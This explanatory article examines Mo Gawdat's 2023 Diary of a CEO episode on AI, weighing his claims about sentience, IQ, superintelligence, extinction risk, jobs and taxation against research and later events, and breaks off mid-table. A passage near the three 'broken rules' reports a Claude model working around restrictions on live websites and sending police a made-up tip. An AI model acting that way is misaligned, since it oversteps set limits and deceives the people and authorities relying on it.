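# Mo Gawdat's 2023 "Emergency Episode" on The Diary of a CEO

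## Gawdat, the podcast and the AI debate before June 2023

On 1 June 2023 *The Diary of a CEO*, a long-form interview podcast hosted by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, released a conversation about artificial intelligence with Mo Gawdat, an Egyptian author and former Google executive. It runs for 1 hour 56 minutes, and its title begins with the words "emergency episode". Gawdat said that AI would soon be far more intelligent than people, that many people would lose their jobs to it within years, and that governments and ordinary listeners had to act at once.

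The word "emergency" was Bartlett's. Early in The Diary of a CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, he asked whether this was an emergency, and Gawdat answered, "I don't like the word. It is an urgency." Gawdat was worried about panic and pointed to COVID. Bartlett later returned to the word and said he wanted it to get people's attention. He had read that a company facing a disruptive rival should "stage a crisis", because people otherwise carry on as they are. By then Gawdat resisted the word little, and he went on to call the situation "beyond an emergency". Bartlett also introduced the episode as probably the most important he had ever recorded, then immediately asked viewers to subscribe, saying that 69% of the channel's viewers had not and that he wanted to lower that to 50%.

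Gawdat had left Google five years before the episode and had published a book of warnings about AI in 2021, so the title's claim that he was "finally" speaking out is wrong.

### Gawdat's career

The notes for The Diary of a CEO's *EMERGENCY EPISODE* (2023) outline Gawdat's career. He started as a systems engineer at IBM Egypt, then moved to NCR, a maker of business machines, in Abu Dhabi, where he handled customers outside finance. He then spent seven and a half years in various roles at Microsoft. In 2007 he joined Google to start its business in emerging markets, and in 2013 he moved to Google X, its division for experimental technology such as self-driving cars and internet balloons. He became Google X's chief business officer and left in 2018.

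These posts were mostly commercial. In a September 2021 interview with Hugo Rifkind for *The Times*, Gawdat described the emerging-markets job as taking Google to "the next four billion" people. In a country like Bangladesh, that meant getting the internet running before anyone could sell advertising on it. He told Bartlett that his work at Google X concerned the link between new technology and the real world. He taught himself to program as a teenager and says he wrote code into his fifties, but he was not an AI researcher.

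Gawdat saw AI development up close. He attended an early confidential briefing about a program that taught itself to play Atari games, given by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought. On the way to his office he walked past robot arms that were learning to pick up toys, and he dates his alarm to the day one of them succeeded. Someone in that position learns a lot about how people at large technology companies think and what their systems can do, but that does not make him an authority on how fast AI will improve, the subject of his boldest claims.

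Publicity about Gawdat tended to blur the difference. *Steven Bartlett appoints ex-Google X lead as ‘industry first’ AI chief*, a trade-press report in Prolific North, says he "oversaw the creation of self-driving cars" at Google X, a much grander description of the job than his own.

The episode notes and the conversation also give different reasons for his leaving. According to the notes, he left to work on making a billion people happier, a mission that grew out of the death of his son Ali in 2014. In the conversation, he says the robot arm prompted his decision to leave. Both could be true, but his first book after the robot arms was about happiness, and his book about AI came four years later.

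### *Scary Smart*

*Scary Smart* (Gawdat, 2021) made the case that Gawdat would later bring to Bartlett's studio. Its subtitle is *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and How You Can Save Our World*, and the "you" refers to the reader. The book is for general readers, not engineers, and the publisher's page carries praise from two authors who also host podcasts, one of whom calls Gawdat "my life guru".

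Gawdat's argument starts from competition. He imagines a woman who designs an Audi on the firm's website, then decides to think about it for a day or two. Within moments BMW shows her a nearly identical car, because an AI system has worked out what she wants and how likely she is to buy. No human marketer could do that, so every car maker needs such a system. Gawdat thinks the same pressure applies in science, finance and war, and concludes that nobody will stop building cleverer machines. He then predicts that these machines will overtake people. The blurb of his book says AI will be a billion times more intelligent than humans by 2049, but on the podcast he said 2045.

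Gawdat's own argument is that people will not be able to control such machines, but that the machines will take their values from what people do and what people ask of them. He told Rifkind that the main uses of AI at present are "selling, gambling, spying and killing". He proposes that people treat AI as they would a child, with affection and by setting a good example, including in how they behave towards one another on social media.

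The book had a fairly warm reception. *Book review*, in the Institution of Engineering and Technology's magazine, reduced its argument to three points: AI is coming, nobody can stop it, and it will be smarter than humans. The reviewer thought it was a good question what would then keep the machines from swatting us like flies, and called Gawdat "well-positioned" to address it. The review cited his post at Google X and his work with start-ups, so the compliment was more about his vantage point than his technical knowledge.

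Rifkind liked Gawdat a great deal and came away "half-convinced". He accepted that AI was a threat, but he dismissed Gawdat's view that even a pebble is conscious because it is aware of gravity, and he could not see how Gawdat's remedy would work. Gawdat had already ruled out a change of course by the advertisers, social media companies and armies who use AI. Rifkind asked why everybody else should change if a few thousand people could not. Gawdat replied that it was no easier, "but it is the only way."

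That reply gives a reason to try but not to expect success. The argument in the first half of the book depends on people being unable to restrain themselves under competition, while the second half depends on them doing so. Gawdat had not really resolved this conflict by June 2023. Near the end of the episode, he told Bartlett that every idea the two of them had come up with turned out to have a loophole.

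### The podcast and its third-time guest

Bartlett started *The Diary of a CEO* in 2017 as a spoken diary about running a business and soon turned it into an interview programme, released as audio and as video on YouTube. In Apple Podcasts' *The Diary Of A CEO team writes a new chapter with subscriptions*, his team describe the show as a place where guests talk "without time constraints, editorial oversight, or a hidden agenda" and the audience forms its own opinion. They add that some guests say it felt like therapy. In *Forking paths in successful lives*, a review for the British Psychological Society, Keites (2022) noted that Bartlett tends to begin with the early experiences that shaped a guest.

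This format suits a life story better than a technical forecast, because there is no second expert in the room and the host, Bartlett, said he was going to "be an idiot" about the subject so that everyone could follow. Bartlett pushed back on Gawdat's policy ideas, often well, but he lacked the expertise to correct him on how AI works.

Podcasting Today's *Steven Bartlett's podcast wears a triple crown for 2022* (2022) reported that the podcast had more than 740,000 YouTube subscribers, up almost 900% in a year, and over 100 million total streams, 15 million of them in the latest month. The podcast finished 2022 at the top of Apple's and Spotify's annual charts. In March 2023, Business Chief Europe (2023) counted 305 episodes and called it one of Europe's biggest podcasts.

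The "Emergency Episode" was Gawdat's third appearance on The Diary of a CEO. Bartlett said that their first conversation, about happiness and loss, had been the most shared podcast episode in the United Kingdom on Apple in 2022. The show's team told Apple Podcasts that Gawdat was Bartlett's "all-time favorite guest" and that his episode had changed the show's growth.

Bartlett had chosen to give AI only a small part in Gawdat's earlier appearances. He recalled on air that when Gawdat came to promote *Scary Smart*, he had thought "nobody really cares about artificial intelligence". He told his researcher to prepare questions on happiness instead, because everyone cares about that, and to leave AI for a couple of questions at the end. "Timing, timing, Steven," Gawdat said. Bartlett places this "last time", but in the story his researchers are telling him who Gawdat is, which fits the first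 visit better.

### What changed in the spring of 2023

The main change was ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, an AI system with billions of adjustable numbers that is trained to predict text. Given a stretch of writing, the model assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that might come next. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the word that actually followed and adjusts each number slightly to make that word more likely. Mathematically, training reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. After the model has trained on trillions of words, its developers train it further on examples and human ratings so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them.

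Gawdat told listeners of The Diary of a CEO that ChatGPT is "simply predicting the next word", which is broadly right, but his longer explanation of how machines learn would mislead them. He described a cycle in which one program writes random code, another scores the results, and the best code is kept and altered slightly. He presented this as how things worked in the early days, but it is trial and error, whereas the adjustments in a language model are calculated. He also said that the code of such a model is only about 2,000 lines long. This is roughly fair for the program, but a short program can do so much because what the model has learned is stored in billions of numbers.

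On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training any model more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. Bartlett told his listeners that the letter called for AI to be "stopped" until people had worked out what was going on, which was broader than the pause it requested.

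At the start of May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton is a computer scientist who has researched neural networks, the technique behind these models, for decades. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reported for the Associated Press that Hinton had resigned to speak about the dangers. He had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and now thought they were very close to doing so. One reason was that AI systems can pass copies of what they have learned to one another almost instantly, which people cannot do. He also feared that governments would use them to sway elections and fight wars.

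Gawdat mentioned Hinton twice in the episode and more or less presented himself as a similar case, another insider who had quit. He told Bartlett that, judging by Hinton's interviews, existential threats were now "certain". Hinton's quoted words in Hamilton's report are alarming but do not go that far. He asked how people would survive machines much more intelligent than themselves, without saying that they wouldn't.

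On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems, signed it. The episode came out two days later. Gawdat and Bartlett discuss the open letter and Hinton's departure but never mention this statement, so they probably recorded the episode before it appeared.

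Throughout the episode, Gawdat used two terms common that spring in his own way. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Gawdat used it to mean one or several artificial brains, each "massively more intelligent than humans", which most researchers would call superintelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Gawdat opened by calling AI "the most existential debate and challenge" humanity will ever face, where "existential" seems to mean little more than "enormous". A little later he said that the existential risk was not what he feared and that nearer dangers came first.

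Others were also warning about AI by then, and Gawdat had recently done so himself. A week before the episode, Jamaica Gleaner's *Artificial intelligence is likely to think of the human race as "scum"* (2023) reported his remarks on another podcast, *Secret Leaders*, where he rated the chance of AI taking that view of us as "very high". Bartlett brought him a much larger audience when the subject had become respectable.

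### The Flight Story appointment

On 31 May, the day before the episode's release, Flight Story, a marketing company that Bartlett had founded with Oliver Yonchev, announced Gawdat as its chief AI officer. The trade press covered the appointment, including Tech.eu in *Ex Google X, Mo Gawdat joins Flight Story*. Bartlett told Prolific North that AI was both the greatest existential risk to life as we know it and the greatest opportunity, and said his company advised brands on using it. Gawdat said that he could not change the course of AI but could "influence the way people perceive it", and was focusing on that.

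The post does not appear in the transcript or in the episode notes on The Diary of a CEO, though the notes list Gawdat's three books, his own podcast and his earlier employers. If the two men recorded some days before the episode's release, the appointment may not have been public yet, but the notes came out after it became public.

The job did not produce Gawdat's opinions, since he had published most of them two years earlier, and the announcement was public. Some of what he said was also bad for business, since he wanted a 98% tax on companies powered by AI. Still, a firm that sells advice on AI does better when its clients feel the matter is urgent, and a host has less reason to press a man he has just hired. When Gawdat tells Bartlett on air that he "should lead this revolution", and Bartlett calls Gawdat an essential voice, it helps to know that they were going into the AI business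 together.

The first product followed within two months, on 25 July, when Flight Story launched an "AI Audit" to guide companies to becoming "AI-enabled", according to Bdaily's *Steven Bartlett’s digital marketing agency launches “industry-first” AI audit offering*. Gawdat introduced it as his first task in the job. Bartlett said many businesses suffered from "AI-FOMO", the fear of missing out on AI. The audit offered them insights into their marketing, more innovative content, simpler buying of advertising space, better websites and apps, more productive teams, and assurances that their use of AI was safe, legal and ethical. In the episode, Gawdat had said he was not interested in continuing to compete "in this capitalist world".

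## What Gawdat said about machines surpassing people

Gawdat traced his belief that machines would overtake people to the robot arms he used to walk past at Google X. Each arm would reach into a basket of children's toys, fail to grip one and show its empty gripper to a camera. He assumed the arms would never work. Then, one Friday after lunch, he saw an arm pick up a soft yellow ball. He joked that Google had spent millions of dollars on a yellow ball. By Monday morning, he said, "every one of them is picking every yellow ball."

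Gawdat told Rifkind a more dramatic version of the story in 2021. In that version, the other arms learned the skill in a day, and two days later they could pick up anything.

### What the robot arms learned

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), a Google study, very probably describes the arms he saw. It used between 6 and 14 arms over two months and recorded about 800,000 attempts to pick things up. Levine thanked colleagues at X in *Deep Learning for Robots* (2016) and put the practice at about 3,000 robot-hours, or 125 days for one arm running nonstop. Hans Peter Brøndmo, who ran Google X's robot project, gave a similar figure in *Everyday robots are (slowly) leaving the lab* (2021). He wrote that in 2016 it took the equivalent of four months for one robot to learn a simple grasp, practising on toys, keys and household items.

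A neural network took a camera image and a proposed movement of an arm's gripper, and estimated the probability that moving that way and closing the fingers would pick something up. The control program drew 64 possible movements at random, kept the six that the network rated highest and drew 64 more that resembled those six. After three rounds, it moved the arm in the best direction it had found. It repeated this process several times a second so that the arm could correct its course on the way down. After each attempt, the software checked whether the fingers had closed on something and compared pictures of the bin before and after the arm dropped whatever it held. Both successes and failures became training data.

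The robot arms in Levine and colleagues' experiment already succeeded in 10 to 30% of attempts when moving completely at random, and in about 70% by the end of the two months. The researchers did not see weeks of failure followed by a breakthrough. They also trained the network on smaller portions of the data to see how fast it improved. It failed in 47.5% of its first 30 grasps when trained on roughly the first eighth of the attempts, 36.7% with a quarter, 25% with half, and 17.5% with all of them.

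Gawdat's memory of the Monday may still be accurate. All the arms used the same network, and Levine wrote that a version trained on the latest attempts went onto the robots the following day (though according to the paper there were only four updates in all). Every arm could therefore have improved over a weekend. But the update would have reflected many thousands of grasps by all the arms, rather than what one arm learned from its first catch of a ball, which Gawdat himself called "a coincidence".

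He also said the machine was "now even better than us at picking it". That may be true for a soft yellow ball, but Levine thought machines had "a very long way to go" to match people even at grasping. Hand skills have been one of the areas where machines have been slowest to catch up. Alphabet, Google's parent company, shut the robot project in 2023 after seven years, according to Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024). In July 2026 Google DeepMind released models that can control a humanoid robot from its feet to its fingertips, but The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* still described the robots as slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

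### Sentience, fear and how machines learn

Gawdat became convinced that there was "a sentience" to the machines when the arm picked up the yellow ball, because nobody had told it how. He was largely right that the arm had not been told, since the engineers did not program the grasp, though they did choose the goal, the test of success and the type of grip. But how a machine acquired a skill does not show whether it feels anything.

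Gawdat's claim that AI is sentient depended on how he defined the word. Sentience normally means the capacity to feel. When Bartlett said it meant being alive, Gawdat agreed and added that a sentient being engages in life with free will, is aware of where it is and what surrounds it, and has a beginning and an end. He said AI meets this definition "in every possible way". His definition leaves out feeling, and he gave no argument that AI has free will. He had told Rifkind that trees and pebbles are conscious too, so he was holding AI to a low standard.

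He treated fear in the same way, defining it as the judgment that a future moment is less safe than the present one. A flood-warning system calculates this for a town whenever a river rises, and hardly anyone thinks it is frightened. Gawdat's definition covers the reasoning that often comes with fear but leaves out what fear feels like, which is the part in dispute. He conceded that today's machines could not yet reason about a tidal wave approaching their data centre.

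Gawdat then predicted that AI would feel more emotions than people do, reasoning that people feel more than a pufferfish because they are more intelligent. But people and pufferfish are both animals whose nervous systems evolved to keep a body alive, so a trend among animals is weak evidence about a machine without that history.

Gawdat's definitions settle the question of machine consciousness by choice of words, but researchers still disagree about it, and much of their disagreement is about where to look. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sorted theories of consciousness by what each treats as decisive: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the living organism, or the organism together with its environment. They then combined the plausibility of each level with evidence about current language models. Depending on their assumptions,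 the probability of consciousness varied from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, but they warn against reading those figures as a measured range.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues tried a similar exercise in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), using 13 perspectives on consciousness and 206 indicators. They found that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, conducted before ChatGPT and cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), 3.39% accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI was conscious, and 82.42% rejected it or leaned against it. Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *AI and Consciousness*. But nobody knew enough in 2023 to call AI "definitely aware", as Gawdat did.

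His trial-and-error account of training also made the machines sound more independent than they are. The robot arms, like ChatGPT, learned through calculated adjustments to the numbers in a network. For the arms, engineers chose the measure of error, and training found numbers that lowered it. The measure was *L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the predicted chance of a successful grasp and *y* is 1 if the grasp worked and 0 if it did not. A training program calculated how *L* would change if each number *w* changed slightly, then moved *w* in the direction that lowered *L*, replacing it with *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step.

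### From an IQ of 155 to 1,600

Gawdat said that ChatGPT had an IQ of 155, compared with 160 for Einstein, and that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than its predecessor. He said another tenfold increase would mean an IQ of 1,600 and "could be a few months away". People would then understand the machine no better than the least intelligent person understands relativity.

The 155 probably comes from Eka Roivainen, a Finnish psychologist who gave ChatGPT part of a standard adult intelligence test in March 2023 and reported the result in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*. A commentator's running list, *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)*, gives the same figure for that month, along with a 152 from another tester. Roivainen used five of the test's 11 parts, all verbal: vocabulary, similarities, comprehension, general information and arithmetic. ChatGPT did very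 well on them, as one might expect of a system trained on a vast amount of text, but it then failed a riddle that asked for the name of the father of Sebastian's children. Gawdat cited the score without mentioning the riddle. Roivainen took the contrast between the two results as a sign that IQ tests miss some aspects of intelligence.

The multiplication is a worse problem, because an IQ score describes a person's place among other people. Testers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, so a score lies (IQ − 100) / 15 deviations from the average. For 155 that is about 3.7, which roughly one person in 8,000 reaches. The highest scorer among 8 billion people would be about 6.3 deviations above the average, at an IQ near 195. Gawdat's figure of 210 for the smartest living human would need a population of nearly nine trillion. A score of 1,600 is 100 deviations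 above the average. On the bell curve, the probability of scoring that high has more than 2,000 zeros after the decimal point, which means the scale doesn't measure anything at that level.

Multiplying an IQ by ten is meaningless because the scale has no true zero. If GPT-4 scored 155 and was ten times smarter than GPT-3.5, as Gawdat's calculation assumes, then GPT-3.5 had an IQ of 15.5. Yet ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 when it first became famous for writing essays and computer code.

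Even the modest version of the comparison is shaky. The full title of *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) calls on researchers to stop testing the models as if they were. A person who scores 155 on vocabulary and arithmetic will usually do well at many other things, which is why the test is useful. Nobody had shown that this held for ChatGPT. Gawdat seemed partly aware of the problem. Within minutes of matching ChatGPT with Einstein, he called it "actually not a very intelligent machine" that repeats the best of what people have written.

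### The four inevitables

Gawdat called his main predictions the inevitables, of which there were three at first and four by the end of his book. The first is that nobody will stop AI, because no company or country trusts the others to stop too. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. The prediction has held up so far, as the laboratories did not pause in 2023 or since. But "inevitable" is too strong, because governments have sometimes overcome the same problem, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

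Gawdat's second claim is that machines will be a billion times smarter than people by 2045. Both numbers were already in Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil, an American inventor whom Gawdat mentions on air, explained how he reached them, unlike Gawdat. He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing, a billion times as much, it would get a billion times humanity's calculating power.

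That is a forecast about the price of computing. Gawdat turned it into a forecast about being "smarter" without giving a unit. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, so a machine as intelligent as people in 2023 would have to double its intelligence about every nine months to get there by the forecast date. Unlike doubling a computer's speed, doubling its intelligence has no agreed definition.

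Gawdat's third prediction was that bad things will happen. It changed during the conversation, and at one point became the question of what life looks like "when you no longer need Drake", the musician whose voice someone had just imitated with AI. Either version is nearly impossible to get wrong.

Gawdat's hope rests on his fourth inevitable, that very intelligent machines will prefer abundance to destruction. He said that people would protect a village from a tiger by killing it, whereas life would create plenty of gazelles on the other side of the village. He thought that people who care about other species tend to be a little more intelligent than people who do not. By extension, a superintelligent machine would see that killing people is "a stupid answer".

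The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued the opposite in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In his view, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Suppose a machine chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value, Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*), summed over possible outcomes *o*. More intelligence gives it better estimates of *P*, the probability of each outcome, and lets it consider more actions. It does not change *U*, how much the machine values each outcome. A machine that places no value on gazelles or villagers would therefore not start to value them by becoming more intelligent.

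Gawdat conceded most of this himself. He said some intelligent people still don't care, because of their value system, not their intelligence. That is Bostrom's point, and it means the fourth inevitable depends on the machines' values, which is why so much of Gawdat's advice is about being good parents to them. Bostrom's argument shows that a clever and indifferent machine is possible, but not that companies will build one. A system trained on human writing may well absorb some human values.

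Even in Gawdat's good ending, people are not in control. He said of people that the machines "may want to restrict their lifestyle", and that everyone will be fine in the long term "because the machines are in charge". Some researchers would count a permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe in itself.

### Why he put AI-caused extinction at zero

Gawdat gave low odds of AI destroying humanity. He put the chance of robots hunting people through the streets at "zero percent". He also described two ways in which AI itself might wipe people out. It might do so by accident, for example by removing oxygen from the air because oxygen rusts its circuits, or it might clear people away like pests to use New York for data centres. He put the chance of these at zero too, "at least not in the next 50, 60, 100 years."

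Gawdat differed from the people who signed the extinction statement of 30 May in putting the risk from machines themselves at zero. The gap is narrower than it looks, because the statement does not specify how extinction would happen and so covers misuse by people, which Gawdat considered the real danger.

His reason was that people would cause a disaster first. Someone would order the killing robots to attack before the robots decided to, or a country would start a war on learning that its enemy had handed its nuclear weapons to a machine. But this does not rule out an AI-caused catastrophe. If *h* is the chance that people cause such a catastrophe first, and *q* is the chance that AI causes one if they do not, then the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is (1 − *h*) × *q*. With *h* at 50% and *q* at 10%, it is 5%. It is zero only if a human-made catastrophe is certain, which Gawdat denied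 when he gave good outcomes "quite a high probability", or if *q* is already zero, which he needed to show.

Gawdat rated accidental destruction by AI at zero, but one of his good outcomes makes that rating harder to defend. He called it "very likely" that AI would become so intelligent that it ignored people and left for the rest of the universe, perhaps through wormholes. The accidental destruction scenario also begins with machines that ignore people, and he never explained why such machines would not damage the planet as they left.

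A weaker claim can still be defended, that people misusing AI is the nearer danger and deserves attention sooner. That claim is enough to support most of what Gawdat said.

### The three broken rules

The episode's most emotional moment came when Gawdat compared the present to a game of Tetris in which someone has just put a block in the wrong place. He told Bartlett that "we always said" not to put AI on the open internet, teach it to code or let agents work with it until people knew it had their interests in mind. An agent here is software that takes a series of actions by itself, including giving instructions to other AI systems.

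It is not clear who "we" were. Some safety researchers had long argued for keeping a powerful AI sealed off, but the industry never adopted these rules. The nearest thing to a common code was a set of 23 principles that more than a thousand researchers endorsed after a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. The principles call for strict safety measures on systems that improve or copy themselves, but they ban none of the three practices. In 2021, OpenAI released a model built for writing code. In March 2023 it began connecting ChatGPT to the web, and hobbyists were soon running the first popular agents on GPT-4. So Gawdat was describing precautions that he and others thought wise, and the companies had not broken a promise.

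All three practices are now routine. Willison observed in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (April 2026) that programmers used to ask ChatGPT for code and then run and test it themselves, but coding agents now run and test it too. OpenAI sells personal agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

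Later events give some support to Gawdat's worry about agents on the open internet. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that in one July case a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, in line with Gawdat's first rule.

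Bartlett asked why people could not pull the plug. Gawdat replied, "Never," and said he thought nobody could control something a billion times smarter. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, gave a more practical reason on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that people won't want to. Companies' valuations depend on wide deployment, millions of people use the systems, and hobbyists run copies on their own machines. Leahy's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, and so far it describes events better.

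### How the dated forecasts have done

Gawdat said that GPT-5 "could be within a few months". OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, 26 months after the episode. Although "could" made the forecast tentative, it was wrong as guidance to listeners. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4, but people could still follow what it wrote, so it did not bring the "true singularity" he had associated with the next tenfold jump.

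Gawdat said that within two years, something "incredibly disruptive" to the whole planet was more likely to come from AI than from climate change. Fortune's *The former chief business officer at Google’s moonshot division* carried the same wording. He was comparing two probabilities, not predicting that AI would cause such a disruption by June 2025, so the absence of a single AI event of that kind by then does not disprove his claim. His opening claim, that AI would "redefine the way the world is" within a few years, was bolder, and he named 2025 and 2026. More than a billion people now use AI, and it has changed programming a great deal, yet most of daily life in December 2026 would be familiar to someone from 2023.

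He did better with a forecast that had no date. The language models of 2023 could not produce anything truly new, he said, but "very soon they'll come up with things we've never found out." In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Gawdat was right, though many people in 2023 thought that a machine trained to predict text would never do such a thing.

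Three days before Alpöge's release, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research work the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Gawdat's picture of a single IQ climbing past Einstein's can't account for both results, because on that scale a machine that can help settle the Riemann hypothesis should find an ordinary research report easy.

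The dates of Gawdat's later predictions have not yet arrived. He told Bartlett that he used to give 2055 as the year by which the two of them would be on an island, either hiding or idle because machines did all the work, and that he now thought 2037 was pivotal. If they did have to hide, he expected it to be because of what people were doing with the machines, and he expected the machines to make things better in the 2040s. He has not scaled back his expectations since. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that AGI would be "better at everything than humans". The island forecast will be easy to check in 2037, but checking his forecast that machines will be a billion times smarter than people by 2045 would first require an agreed way to measure that.

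## His forecasts about work and his advice to governments and listeners

Gawdat's forecasts about work were much nearer-term than his forecast for 2045. He told Bartlett that mass job losses were coming and that whole categories of jobs would disappear. "It may take a year. It may take seven," he said, which gives a range of June 2024 to June 2030. He expected people using AI to take jobs before AI itself did, with each person who had learned the tools doing the work of ten who had not. He thought this would happen within a few years, perhaps two.

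Whether this destroys jobs depends on how much more work customers buy, which Gawdat left out. The number of workers in an occupation is the amount of work customers buy divided by the amount one worker produces. If each worker produces ten times as much, four in five jobs disappear if customers buy twice as much work, and none disappear if they buy ten times as much.

### What has happened to jobs

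The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026. That rate makes the economy look slightly better than it was, because the labour force had shrunk by a million people in a year, as Rainey (2026) noted in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Even so, it is far from mass unemployment.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records to follow a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the group most exposed to language models.

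Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

AI may not be the whole cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) point out in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the gap shrinks when they account for education and that some of the divergence began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in their sample than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

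Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national survey and found that unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Both studies could be right, since a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations because people there were taking longer to find work, not because they were losing it faster.

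The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from a November report by two research groups, covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). It put white-collar employment 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, though the researchers said higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom might explain part of the gap. Layoffs attributed to AI are far fewer. Goldman Sachs counted about 208,000 since May 2023, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). That is a little over one for every thousand American jobs.

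The mass job losses Gawdat predicted have not happened, though his longer deadline is still three and a half years away. He seems to have been right that AI would hurt some workers early, but the evidence poorly fits his idea that workers would lose out to other workers. The person typically hurt so far is someone whose first job was never advertised, and learning to use ChatGPT helps that person only if an employer is hiring.

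### Furlough, human connection and a bet

Gawdat also expected "furlough with AI within the next year", meaning that governments would pay people whose work had stopped, as Britain did during COVID. Neither Britain nor the United States had introduced such a scheme by the end of June 2024. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill, described in CBS News's *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. Furlough was an odd model for Gawdat to choose because it keeps workers attached to jobs that will come back, and he thought these jobs would not.

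He told Bartlett that the only thing that would remain "in the medium term is human connection". People still buy a few hand-built cars, he said, and a few would still want a book by a human, even with typing errors. Bartlett was unconvinced and brought up ABBA's hologram show in London and an influencer whose AI copy had earned more than $70,000 in a week from men who paid to talk to it. Gawdat then agreed that some people would prefer artificial relationships to real ones, which weakened his claim that human connection would remain.

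In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice, and had fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge. This suggests a dividing line other than human contact, since plenty of practical work involves little of it. If human connection survives as work, it may be because people decide to protect it. Bill Gates has since proposed keeping some jobs, such as child care, for people even where a machine could do them, an idea that two lawyers discussed in Paul, Weiss' *Bill Gates on the “Turbulent AI Era”*.

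Gawdat also offered to bet that Bartlett would be interviewing an AI within two years. This was a low bar for AI, because Bartlett could have put a conversation with ChatGPT on the podcast that same week. He had already asked it for questions to put to Gawdat, and had recently quizzed it about how it might make humans extinct.

### The 98% tax

Gawdat called on governments to "tax AI powered businesses at 98%". The tax would slow the companies down and pay for supporting the people they displaced, or for research on keeping AI safe. Later in the conversation he lowered the rate to "70, 80". He never said what the tax would be a percentage of, and its effect depends heavily on that. The example below shows the effect on a company with sales of 100, first with costs of 80 and then with costs of 130.

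| Tax | Costs of 80 | Costs of 130 |
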